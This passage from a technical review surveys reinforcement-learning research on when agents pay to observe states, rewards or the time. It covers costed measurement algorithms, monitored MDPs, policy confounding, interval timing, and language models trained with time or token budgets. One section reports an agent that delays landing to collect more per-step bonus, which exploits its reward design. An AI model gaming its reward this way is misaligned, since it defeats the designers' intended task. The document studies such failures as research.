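Later work has clarified when agents learn to explore without methods designed to encourage it. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model with three billion parameters to play three-armed slot machines, using only the reward from the game. On their scale, 0 is random play and 1 is always pulling the best arm. When the agent played the same machine for 30 episodes on average, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling. When the machine changed after every episode, the score fell to 0.04, because nothing the agent learned was useful later. The score also fell to about zero when the agent's memory was too short.

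This result is compatible with Norman and Clune's because the training data came from random actions rather than from the agent's own choices. The agent could therefore keep learning from exploratory episodes even while its own policy avoided exploring, which removes the last step of the loop. The experiment's slot machines also had no safe arm, and the researchers filled the agent's memory with the results of random actions before each test. The experiment shows that ordinary reward can teach an agent to explore if something else supplies the experience, but not that an agent gathering its own data would learn to explore when a safe option is available.

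Researchers have since applied similar ideas to language models that act over many steps. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning often gives such agents a fixed policy that adapts poorly to new tasks, and instead trains them across several episodes of each task. *ICA* (2026) addresses the delay between fetching information and being rewarded for it. It estimates which web pages helped a search agent and credits the steps that retrieved them, while the outcome determines the credit for the final answer. When an attempt fails, the method favours further searching over answering too early.

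*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) lets a search agent attempt a question several times and can ignore the reward from attempts set aside for exploration. This helped on a task that required several rounds of searching. E-RL² also ignores exploration rewards, but agents trained with it still failed to use the map or the sign in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The results probably differ because a language model can already make some use of a relevant web page when training begins, whereas Liu and colleagues' agents had to learn from scratch what a map or a sign meant.

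## Experiments that charge for each observation

The agents that ignored a map or a sign had to walk to it before they could read it. In another group of experiments, agents can observe without first walking to a source of information. At each step, the agent picks an ordinary action, such as moving left, and decides whether to see the resulting state. Looking subtracts a fixed amount from its reward but takes no extra time, and what the agent sees is complete and correct. Researchers can therefore vary only the amount subtracted and count how often the agent looks.

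According to a survey in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn, 2023), environments differ in what they return when an agent skips an observation. Some return a blank, which the agent may fill in with its own prediction. Others return the last state the agent observed, with a flag marking it as old.

### Measuring less when the next state is predictable

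Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, proposed an early algorithm for this setting, AMRL-Q. It extends Q-learning as follows:

1. The agent keeps an estimate for every action with measuring and another without, and usually takes the option with the highest estimate. The options with measuring start slightly higher, so at first it measures.
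2. If it measures, it pays, sees the next state and adds the transition to a table of counts.
3. If it doesn't, it guesses the next state from the table.
4. It updates its estimates using the reward minus any payment, and carries on from the state it saw or guessed.

One test used a chain of 11 positions in which every move works as intended. Once the agent has tried each move in each position, its table predicts the next state perfectly, so measuring adds no information. AMRL-Q learned to reach the end about as fast as ordinary Q-learning, which was penalized 0.05 at every step for measuring. In fewer than 30 episodes, AMRL-Q had replaced all its measurements with predictions, without any loss.

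The benefit is less clear in a simulated taxi task. AMRL-Q averaged 12.1 measurements per episode and Q-learning 14.8, but AMRL-Q took about half a step more. Each step reduces the reward by 1 and each measurement reduces it by 0.01, so AMRL-Q gained about 0.03 from taking fewer measurements and lost about 0.5 from the extra driving, if the difference in steps isn't just noise.

When the chain sometimes swapped left and right, stopping measurement too early hurt performance. An agent whose measuring options started only 0.005 higher relied on its table before the table was accurate, and it lost track of its position. It needed more steps and more measurements than an agent whose measuring options started 0.01 higher.

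### An algorithm that cannot value a measurement

In *Act-Then-Measure*, Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) identify a more basic problem with AMRL-Q, which is that it always ends up not measuring. In their account, the algorithm keeps two estimates for each action, one with measuring and one without. It updates both together using the same reward and next state, but subtracts a penalty c from the one with measuring. That estimate therefore settles exactly c below the other, even if seeing the state would let the agent choose far better at the next step.

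The higher starting value only postpones this. If that value is β and each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance, then after n updates the option with measuring leads by

β · 0.9ⁿ − c · (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

With β = 0.1, the lead disappears at the 11th update if the charge is 0.05 and at the 23rd if it is 0.01. The formula doesn't include the value of the measurement. Unlike the loop in the clock task, this failure can't be fixed by practice and exploration, because the algorithm gives measuring no credit for the better choice that follows.

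### Two ways to value a measurement

*Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (Nam, Fleming and Brunskill, 2021) calls the same kind of task an "action-contingent noiselessly observable Markov decision process", or ACNO-MDP. The paper's main algorithm, Observe-then-Plan, observes the state at every step for a fixed number of early episodes, incurring the cost each time, and uses these observations to estimate each action's effects and rewards. A POMDP planner then uses the estimates to decide when later observations are worth their cost. In the clock task, such an agent would read the clock and try both jobs until it knew the payoffs, so it couldn't get stuck through lack of practice.

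Nam and colleagues prove that the number of episodes this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the episode length. They acknowledge that this count leaves out the charges the agent incurs while exploring, which could be large.

One experiment tested Observe-then-Plan on simulated sepsis patients, with 720 possible states and five treatment decisions per episode. With a penalty of 0.1 per observation, Observe-then-Plan had an average score of 0.754, compared with 0.492 for an agent that always observed and 0.593 for a general-purpose network with memory. When the penalty fell to 0.05, the agent that always observed improved to 0.638, while Observe-then-Plan stayed about the same at 0.740. Observe-then-Plan was the only learner to beat 0.693, the score for keeping the patient alive and in hospital for all five steps.

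Krale and colleagues wanted something cheaper to compute than a full POMDP plan. Their algorithm, Dyna-ATMQ, chooses the action first and then decides whether to measure:

1. It picks the action with the best average value over its current belief, as QMDP does.
2. It predicts its belief after that action, b′, and finds the action it would take next if it didn't look, a*.
3. For each possible next state, it works out how much better the best action there would be than a*. The average of these gains, minus the price, is the "measuring value".
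4. It measures if that value isn't negative. It also measures the first 20 times it takes an action from a state it is sure of, to learn what the action does.

In symbols,

measuring value = γ · Σ_s b′(s) · [ max_a Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*) ] − c

In the original clock task, a* is the quick job. The gain is 0.4 if there is time and 0 if there isn't, so the measuring value is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.15, the same as the net gain from the value-of-information formula.

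The method can choose a worse route because step 1 ignores the cost of later measurements. Suppose one route earns 1 but needs ten measurements at 0.05 each, and another earns 0.99 and needs none. The algorithm takes the first route and nets 0.5. Krale and colleagues prove that the loss can't exceed the cost of measuring at every step, and that it reaches that amount in the worst case.

### What happens as the price rises

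Krale and colleagues also built a test with a known break-even observation cost. From the start, an action leads to a good state with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Repeating the action earns 1 from the good state and nothing from the bad one, but the agent can also return to the start and try again. Without looking, its best strategy is to repeat the action, which earns 0.8 on average. If it looks each time and returns to the start from the bad state, it always earns 1 and needs 1.25 looks on average. Looking is therefore worthwhile if each look reduces the reward by less than 0.16.

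The table gives the average return after training, with the number of measurements per episode in brackets. ATMQ is Dyna-ATMQ without the extra practice on simulated steps.

| Algorithm | Price 0.05 | Price 0.10 | Price 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.94 (1.25) | 0.88 (1.25) | 0.80 (0) |
| Dyna-ATMQ | 0.93 (1.34) | 0.86 (1.14) | 0.82 (0.16) |
| ATMQ | 0.94 (1.30) | 0.76 (0.50) | 0.78 (0.11) |
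| Observe-then-Plan | 0.94 (1.18) | 0.81 (0) | 0.79 (0) |
| AMRL-Q | 0.82 (0) | 0.80 (0) | 0.78 (0) |

These are averages over 250 episodes, so differences of two or three hundredths mean little. AMRL-Q behaves the same way at all three charges. When each observation carries a charge of 0.20, never observing is correct, and AMRL-Q's policy is as good as any. At 0.05, the same policy falls about 0.14 short of the best.

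At a charge of 0.10, Observe-then-Plan never measured, although measuring would have earned it about 0.07 more. A shortage of experience is an unlikely explanation, because it had taken every observation during its exploration phase. Its planner is a more likely cause, since it estimates values from a limited number of simulated episodes. Over a wider range of charges, every algorithm stopped measuring before the charge reached 0.16. Krale and colleagues suggest that small errors in the estimates could explain this for their own method. Such errors lose little reward near the break-even charge. At 0.15, for example, measuring adds only about 0.01.

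The mistakes reduced the reward more on a small frozen lake, where the agent crosses a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice and each look subtracts 0.05 from the reward. When every move worked as intended, all the algorithms correctly chose not to look, reached the goal and earned 1. In another version, half of the moves carry the agent two squares instead of one, and it can't tell which without looking. ATMQ looked 2.65 times per episode and earned 0.75. AMRL-Q and Observe-then-Plan still never looked and earned 0.41 and 0.40, so they missed nearly half of the achievable reward.

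### Neural networks that stop looking near the goal

The agents above used lookup tables. For larger problems, Bellinger and colleagues adapted standard deep-learning algorithms in a 2021 pole-balancing study. Whenever the agent didn't measure, it received its last measured state. Because each measurement reduced its reward, the agent measured only at every other step. It still kept the pole up for the full 200 steps, so half of the measurements were unnecessary. Its best returns were about 190, 180 and 170 when each measurement deducted 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively, while measuring at every step would have earned 180, 160 and 140.

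Tripling the charge for each measurement did not change how often the agent measured. The study attributes this to the design, which limits a standard agent to one step without measuring. Agents with a recurrent memory skipped more than half of the measurements. Memory therefore had more effect than the charge on how often agents measured.

On a simulated moon landing, the same kind of agent measured constantly at first, then at every other step, and not at all near the ground. According to the 2021 study, it stopped because it no longer needed to look. Bellinger and colleagues tested this agent again in a 2023 paper, under the name OSMBOA, with less reassuring results. Once OSMBOA estimated that it would succeed, it stopped measuring for the rest of the episode. If something unexpected happened after that, it couldn't notice. In the video game Pong, it then generally lost the point, and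 on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a jointed arm above a line, it sometimes took much longer than necessary.

In DMSOA, the agent introduced in the 2023 paper, one network chooses an action and a second chooses how many times in a row to apply it, up to three in the reported runs. The agent always measures after the last repetition, so it can't stop measuring permanently.

| Task | Steps DMSOA measured | Steps OSMBOA measured | Better at the task |
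|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 44% | 73% | DMSOA |
| Acrobot | 69% | 49% | DMSOA |
| Moon landing | 39% | 75% | DMSOA |

DMSOA observed less often than OSMBOA in two of the tasks and performed better at them, perhaps because it observes at the end of each sequence, when it has to choose a new action. On Acrobot, OSMBOA observed less often and performed worse. DMSOA also earned more total reward on that task, which shows that a better policy than OSMBOA's was available.

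These agents get a bonus for each step they take without observing, rather than a penalty for each observation. The bonus gives them a reason to delay finishing the task, which a penalty would not. In the moon-landing task, OSMBOA landed successfully less often than DMSOA but had a slightly higher total reward, because it stayed in the air longer and so collected more reward.

Two papers from 2025 drop some of the simplifying assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* covers tasks where the agent's ordinary actions determine whether it sees the state, with no separate option to measure. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, measuring can change the next state. For instance, a health app that keeps asking how its user feels may annoy the user into ignoring it, and the harm appears days later. The agent has to learn about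 this harm from experience, whereas in the earlier experiments the designers subtracted a penalty immediately.

### Paying to see the reward

Most of these agents received their reward at every step, whether or not they measured. The 2023 paper argues that an agent can't know how well an action worked without measuring the result, so when DMSOA skips a measurement, it receives only its bonus for that step.

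In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) charged the agent each time it observed its reward. In a clinical trial, for example, the reward is the patient's recovery, and measuring it may require an expensive test. The agent still earns rewards it doesn't see, but it can't learn from them.

On a slot machine with several arms and hidden rewards, the best plan is to pay to see the rewards for a while and then stop for good. If an observation isn't worth its price now, it won't be later either, because the agent will have learned nothing in the meantime and will have fewer pulls left in which to use the information. An agent that never looks at the end of training may therefore be behaving perfectly, provided it looked enough earlier. In the clock task, by contrast, the time remaining varies between episodes, and a reading is as useful in the thousandth episode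 as in the first.

Deciding when to stop is difficult because a single look usually doesn't change which action is best. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.6. Another gives either 1 or 0, and an agent that started with no idea of the odds has seen each outcome once, so it expects 0.5. If it pays for one more look and sees a 1, its estimate rises to 0.6, which only ties with the safe arm. A planner that values one look at a time therefore assigns this look no value and stops. But if the agent took two looks and saw a 1 both times, its estimate would rise to 0.67. With 1,000 pulls left, switching arms would then gain about 67 in total reward. The chance of seeing two 1s is 0.3, so the two looks are worth about 20 on average. Similarly, the first growl in the tiger problem isn't enough on its own to change the agent's decision.

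Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that takes this into account. The agent estimates how many consecutive observations it would need to change its choice and multiplies that number by the charge for each one. It observes if the total is small enough compared with what it expects to lose by committing now. In simulations with charges of 2 and 50, the rule never quite beat the best alternative but was more consistent across charges. In another test, where the only reward lay at the end of a ten-step chain, an agent that made no charged observations did remarkably well when the charge was high. The researchers attribute this to the task's difficulty and to the agent's optimistic initial beliefs, which sent it in a useful direction anyway.

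*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) generalises the problem to settings where a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees its reward. The monitor might be a supervisor who sometimes leaves the room. While she is away, the agent has the same task but gets no feedback.

A second paper from the same year, *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024), shows how an agent can come to avoid the observations it would learn from. An agent stands in a corridor with a small coin close by on the left and a large one far away on the right. To see what a coin is worth, it must press a button, at a cost. Suppose the agent starts with high estimates for everything, as in many exploration methods. It takes the left coin without seeing its value, so it has no reason to lower its estimate. Both coins still look equally good and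 the left one is closer, so it takes that one every time. It never presses the button, because doing so has a known cost and no apparent benefit.

In the clock task, high initial estimates quickly led the agent to stop taking the shortcut, because each job with a lower reward than estimated corrected the estimate that had led the agent to choose it. In the corridor, the agent never gets that correction. Parisi and colleagues call the result a "vicious cycle", in which the agent needs to explore to learn the rewards, but its wrong estimates of them direct its exploration.

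They tested six ways of exploring on small grids, with 100 runs each. A large coin was worth 1 and a small one 0.1. In most versions, the agent lost 0.2 for observing the reward, twice the value of a small coin. The standard methods learned fairly quickly when all rewards were visible, but often settled on poor policies when they weren't, even in a version with no penalty for observing, where half of the nonzero rewards were hidden at random.

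Only the paper's own method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every grid and monitor. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each situation. When the least-tried combination falls too far behind, the agent tries it, following a route it learned without using rewards. The agent therefore eventually presses the button, whatever value it assigns to the coins. The best final policy in all these tasks is to collect the large coin without incurring the charge for observing its reward, but an agent must first incur that charge to learn this policy.

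Trying everything works on a small grid but is impractical when there are too many possibilities to count. It also doesn't help if some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does. The agent in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explores new actions but becomes cautious about those whose rewards it may never see. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, let agents apply what they learn in monitored situations to unmonitored ones. The agent then needs fewer observations, but it cannot check its guesses about situations that no one monitors.

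### People who pay to look at a clock

*The cost of monitoring in time-based prospective memory* (Laera and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment similar to the clock task, but with human participants. The analysis covered 206 people, who had to judge whether strings of letters were English words and also remember to press a key every two minutes, five times in all. A press counted if it came within six seconds of the right moment. Participants could bring up a clock whenever they liked.

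One group heard nothing about money. The other two started with 100 points, which they knew would become a cash bonus, and lost 10 for each missed press. One of these groups also lost 2.5 points for each look at the clock.

| Group | Average looks | Presses on time | Share of looks in the last 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 32.0 | 91% | 46% |
| Penalty for misses | 32.0 | 95% | 50% |
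| Penalty for misses and looks | 14.6 | 84% | 58% |

When each look lost them points, people looked less than half as often as the group that looked for free, and they saved a larger share of their looks for the end of each interval. They also missed more presses, but they do not seem to have looked too little. Making 17.4 fewer looks saved them about 44 points, and the additional misses lost them about 5.5.

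Participants in this group may even have looked too often. On average, they lost about 44 points, 36 on looks and 8 on misses. They would have lost only slightly more, 50 points, if they had ignored the clock and missed all five presses, and only 12.5 if they had taken one well-timed look per press. But they didn't know what a point was worth in money, and they may have wanted to do the task well for its own sake. The number of looks also varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 16.

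When a trained agent loses points for each look, its accuracy can fall while its total score rises, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that it has settled on a shortcut. *Incentives and practice improve prospective memory performance in older adults* reports a correlation of 0.65 between looking and accuracy. That doesn't show that looking improves accuracy, because careful people may both look more often and be more accurate.

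The experiment can't show whether an agent would learn to look. The participants knew the rules and the prices, had practised, and had been reading clocks since childhood, so they started with a q close to 1. They could also feel roughly how much time had passed, which may be how they knew when to save a look for later. An untrained agent is more like someone with an unfamiliar dial, who has to work out from the final score alone what the dial shows and whether it is worth consulting.

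## Experiments with time limits

In *The cost of monitoring in time-based prospective memory*, people could choose whether to look at a clock. Most experiments with time limits don't give agents this choice. They either hide the time from the agent or automatically include it in the agent's input at every step. Only some recent work on language models requires the agent to call a tool to get the time.

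### What an agent loses when the time is hidden

Pardo and colleagues compared agents that couldn't see the time remaining with agents that saw it without giving up any reward. In their Last Moment problem, each episode lasts a fixed number of steps, T. An agent starts in a safe place, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1. After the jump it can't go back, and it loses 1 at every further step until the episode ends. The best plan is to jump on the last step, which earns 1.

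An agent that sees only its location can't follow this plan, because every moment before the jump looks the same. If the episode has three or more steps, the best it can do is never jump and earn 0, so knowing the time adds 1 to the expected reward. With two steps, deciding by coin toss at each step earns 0.25 on average, an exception the paper omits.

If the agent instead received a penalty each time it checked the time, an agent without memory would have to check at every step to be sure of catching the last one. In an episode of T steps, checking would be worthwhile only if each penalty were less than 1/T. With a penalty of 0.05, the agent would gain nothing by checking in episodes of 20 steps or more. An agent that can count would need to check only once, at the start, or not at all if every episode had the same length.

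Hiding the time causes a different kind of harm in the Two-Goal Gridworld. The agent starts in a random cell and has three steps to reach a goal with a reward of 50 in one corner or a goal with a reward of 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, and staying put gives 0. The best policy is to head for a goal if there is time to reach it and otherwise stay put. That choice depends only on the starting cell, because an agent that follows the policy always reaches the goal it heads for in time, so an agent that already knows the policy doesn't need a clock.

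Q-learning without the time still learned a worse one. The agent moved at random during training, so it passed through each cell with one, two or three steps left and averaged over these cases. In a third of them the episode ended after the next move. For a cell that isn't next to a goal, the estimate settled at

v(s) = −1 + (2/3) · 0.99 · v(best neighbouring cell)

A cell next to the larger goal has a value of 49, so cells two, three and four moves away have values of about 31, 20 and 12. But an agent that starts four moves away can't reach the goal in three steps. It sets off anyway and loses 3, although it would lose nothing by staying put. An agent with a separate table of estimates for each time step learned to stay.

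Pardo and colleagues point out that algorithms that learn from complete returns don't make this mistake. It comes from how Q-learning bases each estimate on the next one. In the Last Moment problem, by contrast, no algorithm can succeed without knowing the time. So even if showing an agent the time during training improves it, the trained agent may not need to know the time.

The Queue of Cars, another of their problems, is closer to the clock task. A driver stuck behind a slow queue receives a reward of 1 for reaching an exit nine places ahead before time runs out. At each step, waiting has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but also a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. With unlimited time, a driver who always waits is sure to arrive, while one who always overtakes arrives only 35% of the time. With nine steps left, always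 overtaking succeeds 13% of the time and always waiting 0.2%.

Agents that saw the time learned to adjust their choice to the time and distance left. Agents that didn't see it settled on fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking, which differed from one training run to the next. Both groups used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm.

Pardo and colleagues also tested 19 standard simulated control tasks, and showing agents the time improved performance on several of them. Agents that couldn't see the time often kept up at first but fell behind later. As they improved, they survived until the time limit more often, so situations that looked identical to them began to lead to different returns. In one task, a hopping robot that could see the time learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance.

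### Agents that keep time without a clock

An agent may be able to track time without looking at a clock. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a task borrowed from animal research. The agent controls where it looks on a screen that shows no clock. Two flashes appear, between 0.17 and 1.67 seconds apart, and after the second the agent has to wait for the same interval before looking at a target.

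An agent with a recurrent memory learned to do this almost perfectly, even with intervals it hadn't trained on. The network had, in effect, built a timer. Activity in its memory rose steadily between the flashes and then fell, returning to its starting level when the interval had passed again.

An agent with no memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. After the first flash, it moved its gaze along a fixed path, so where it was looking depended on how much time had passed. After the second flash, its gaze switched to another path, which reached the target at about the right moment. Removing an agent's memory is therefore not enough to prevent it from keeping time.

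In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to press a button on every fourth frame of a video, again without a clock. The trained agent still scored 5.00, the maximum per episode, when the researchers replaced the video with a blank screen. But agents trained on a blank screen from the start never learned the task. An agent with a clock might likewise rely on it early in training and stop looking at it once it can keep time itself, although neither study tested this.

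In the original clock task, reading the clock reduces the reward by 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if the agent's belief that there is time lies between 0.125 and about 0.917. Suppose an agent can judge without the clock whether there is time, and is right in 92% of episodes. Its belief before looking is then either 0.92 or 0.08, so it should never read the clock. It would be hard to distinguish from an agent that had failed to learn to read the clock, except that it would sometimes take the long job and usually be right.

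These agents could keep time by counting their steps, which all took equally long. Keeping time is harder for language models that use tools. As Ma and colleagues point out, tools take an unpredictable amount of time, so the amount of text a model has written is a poor guide to how long it has been working.

### How a settled policy makes an observation look redundant

An agent can also stop using an observation because its own habits have made it unnecessary. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. Its main example, the Frozen T-Maze, has no clock. The agent sees a green or purple signal without penalty in the starting cell and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It can't see the signal from any other cell, but it can remember it. The right goal gives a reward of 1, the wrong goal gives −1, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1.

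An agent that wanders around the maze has to remember the signal until it reaches a goal. A trained agent takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From the second step on, its location reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

Suau and colleagues then tested the trained agents with a patch of ice halfway along the paths, which makes an agent on the upper path slide to the lower one, and vice versa. An agent that remembered the signal could cross back, losing a few tenths of a point. The PPO agents could no longer choose the correct goal because they relied on their location, which now indicated the wrong goal.

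The researchers also tracked how this habit formed. At several points in training, they switched the colour of the signal in the agent's input and measured how much its choices changed. Before training, the colour had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the upper corner near the end of the maze. By 100,000 steps, it had no effect there and influenced only the first move. The agent had learned to use the signal where it chooses a goal and then lost that ability, while its reward in the ordinary maze stayed high.

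The formal definition compares two predictions. Let Φ(s) be the part of the situation that the agent takes into account, such as its location. Policy π confounds Φ if, for some situation and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch occurs in predictions of what happens next. The left side is the reward that follows when the agent arrives there by its usual policy. On the right, "do" means that someone puts the agent there regardless of how it would normally arrive. An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual route always earns 1. If someone placed it there without regard to the signal, it would earn 1 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.

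An agent with this habit is following the best policy for the maze it trained in, not a shortcut policy, and remembering the signal for longer would not increase its reward there. The habit does harm only when something pushes the agent off its usual route.

Policy confounding could still make a shortcut harder to abandon. Suau and colleagues mention a policy that always stays in one place. Its reward never varies, so an agent following it needs no observations. Always taking the quick job is a policy of this kind, because it earns 0.6 whatever the time. During a long run of quick jobs, an agent that once knew how to act on a clock reading might forget how, and so lose its reason to start reading the clock again.

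More varied experience helped in some cases. PPO learns only from recent episodes, and its agents failed the altered versions of all three mazes in the study. DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, also trains on stored experience from earlier policies. It passed the icy test when it stored the last 100,000 steps but did worse when it stored only 10,000. Taking a random action 10% of the time made up for the smaller store. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also worked in the Frozen T-Maze, but not in a maze where the agent had to remember whether it had picked up a key. All three mazes are tiny grids, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic tasks.

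### When the clock itself is the shortcut

In another example from the same paper, Watch the Time, the agent sees both its location and the current time step for free. It has to cross a grid to reach a goal that gives a reward of 1, while avoiding cells that carry a penalty of 0.1. It always starts in the same place, so once trained it follows the same route and is in the same place at a given step every time. It can therefore ignore its location and choose each move from the time step alone. An agent that does this would make every later move in the wrong place if it were delayed by one step.

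Suau and colleagues present this as a thought experiment inspired by earlier evidence that game-playing agents pay attention to on-screen timers. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested a similar failure in simulated robots. In one task, a robot must move a cube a given number of times and then press a button. Its memory holds 32 images from evenly spaced moments in the episode, each labelled with its time, so the robot can again see the time without taking any action to find it out.

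The robot normally succeeded in 47 of 50 episodes. When the researchers made it stand still twice for five seconds, it succeeded in only 16, mostly because it pressed the button too early. It never succeeded in episodes that required two or more moves. When the pauses took place but weren't recorded in the robot's memory, it succeeded almost as often as normal, so the interruption itself wasn't the problem.

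Changing only the time labels had a similar effect. When the labels ran 50% fast, the robot succeeded 18 times, and all of its failures were early presses. When they ran at half speed, it made extra moves. The demonstrations it learned from were so evenly paced that elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed moves 89% of the time. A version trained without time labels still failed when there were pauses, because images from the pauses took up space in its memory and made it seem that more had happened. Adding pauses to the training data didn't fix the problem either.

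These robots learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show that reward-based training would have the same effect. But it suggests that frequent use of a clock is not a sign of good information-gathering, because the robots used the time instead of observing how often they had moved the cube, which was the information they needed.

### Too much deliberation when time is free

An agent can learn to gather too much information if training leaves out part of the cost of gathering it. In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with agents that choose how long to think.

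In each episode, the agent faces one task with a deadline 0.3, 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds away. It sees a measure of the task's difficulty and, without having to check, the time available. It then picks one of five modes of deliberation, which take from 0.2 to 5 seconds. Slower modes are more accurate. Success gives a reward of 4, and a wrong or late answer gives −2. The researchers trained one agent with deliberation that used up the available time and another with deliberation that was instantaneous, then tested both under real deadlines.

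| | Trained with time charged | Trained with free time |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the slowest mode | 21.2% | 93.6% |
| Timed out | 0% | 79.0% |
| Succeeded | 46.7% | 16.1% |
| Average return | 0.80 | −1.03 |

The paper's formula for the probability of success, σ(quality − 3.5 × difficulty), makes it possible to check how good these policies are. Here σ is the logistic function, quality rises from 0 for the fastest mode to 3.2 for the slowest, and difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1. Averaging over difficulty gives the best achievable result for each deadline:

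| Time available | Slowest mode that fits | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.2 s | 19% |
| 1 s | 0.8 s | 32% |
| 2 s | 1.6 s | 47% |
| 4 s | 3 s | 63% |
| 8 s | 5 s | 77% |

If the five deadlines are equally likely, the best policy succeeds 47.4% of the time and uses the slowest mode in a fifth of episodes. The agent trained with time counted against it came very close to this. The other agent more or less always used the slowest mode, a policy that times out in 80% of episodes and succeeds in about 15%.

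The second agent had learned its own task well, succeeding in 75.6% of episodes when deliberation took no time. The deadline was in its input throughout training but never affected its reward, so training gave it no reason to respond to the deadline. In a harder version with ten tasks in a row, where time spent on one task reduces the time for the next, the second agent missed 88.9% of deadlines and the first missed 3.7%. Li and colleagues trained each agent only once, but the gaps are large and the calculation explains them.

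The same mistake could occur in the clock task if the designer set no penalty for readings in training but each reading took time after deployment. Changing the reward for looking would not fix this unless the designer also made time pass during training as it does after deployment.

### Language models that see their remaining time

*Interoception*, a 2026 Stanford course report by Singh, describes a language model's use of a free clock during training. The model, Qwen3-4B, played Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each problem had a time budget of 1 to 40 seconds. The model reasoned in short chunks, and after each one a message reported the time elapsed and remaining. The time was simulated from the amount of text, at about 4.5 seconds per full chunk.

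Before training, the model solved 15% of the problems, and its answer times had a correlation of 0.79 with the budget. Singh then trained it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy rose to 55%, but the correlation fell to −0.01, meaning that answer times had almost no linear relation to the budget. The model gave no answer to 42% of problems, and on average it used about four times the budget.

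The reward gave the model no reason to use a clock, so it may not have unlearned how to use one, although it looks that way. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 however late it was, and nothing stopped the model when it reached its time budget. Knowing the time therefore had no value, and the best policy was to keep working until it found a solution. The trained model seems to have done roughly that, since about 95% of the answers it gave were correct.

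Singh tried several other rewards, most of which include a timeliness score. This score is 1 for an answer within the budget T and T/t for an answer at a later time t. The "closeness" score is highest for an answer given exactly when the budget ends.

| Reward | Accuracy | Correlation with budget | Problems answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.15 | 0.79 | 100% |
| Correctness only | 0.55 | −0.01 | 58% |
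| Correctness × timeliness | 0.41 | 0.16 | 78% |
| Correctness + 0.10 × timeliness | 0.39 | −0.09 | 52% |
| Correctness + 0.15 × timeliness | 0.50 | −0.06 | 58% |
| Correctness + 0.30 × timeliness | 0.17 | 0.90 | 100% |
| Correctness + 0.30 × closeness, lenient on early answers | 0.17 | 0.92 | 100% |
| The same, stricter | 0.34 | −0.19 | 96% |
| The same, strictest | 0.21 | 0.88 | 100% |

Multiplying correctness by timeliness reduces the reward for late answers but gives the model little reason to stop at the time limit. A wrong answer gets no reward even if it is on time, while a correct answer that takes twice the time limit gets 0.5. A model that has no solution by the time limit therefore does better to keep looking. A clock might help it choose a faster method, but not decide when to give up.

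Adding timeliness as a separate term does reward the model for stopping. In the version with the largest bonus, a wrong answer within the budget earns 0.30, much like the quick job in the clock task. The model trained on that reward answered on time but solved few problems, earning at most 0.17 + 0.30 = 0.47 on average. Under the same reward, the model trained with a bonus of 0.15 would have earned at least 0.50 from correct answers alone, and the one trained only on correctness at least 0.55. Training therefore failed to reach a better policy that was available. The model's behavior correlated strongly with the budget even though it had converged on the safe reward, so such a correlation isn't evidence of a good policy.

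In another attempt, Singh first trained the model to keep to the budget and then rewarded only correctness, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The correlation returned to about zero at every penalty strength he tried. He concludes that the rewards produce either good timing or good accuracy, with no intermediate result.

That conclusion needs more support because it comes from a student project that used one model, one game and simulated time, with a single training run per setting. Among the three closeness rewards, the one with the middle setting gave a quite different result from the other two. Singh attributes the difference to chance variation between runs.

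Li and colleagues' second experiment shows that a model can learn both. They gave Qwen3-8B mathematics problems with a budget of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (the units of text a model produces) in place of a time limit. The prompt stated the budget, and the model received a reward of 1 only if its answer was correct and within budget. They trained a comparison model with the same 8,000-token cap but rewarded it for correctness alone.

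| | Reward requires meeting the budget | Correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct within 1,000 tokens | 73.3% | 28.4% |
| Correct at any length, when asked for 1,000 | 76.5% | 78.6% |
| Average length when asked for 1,000 | 421 | 1,892 |
| Average length when asked for 8,000 | 1,409 | 2,413 |

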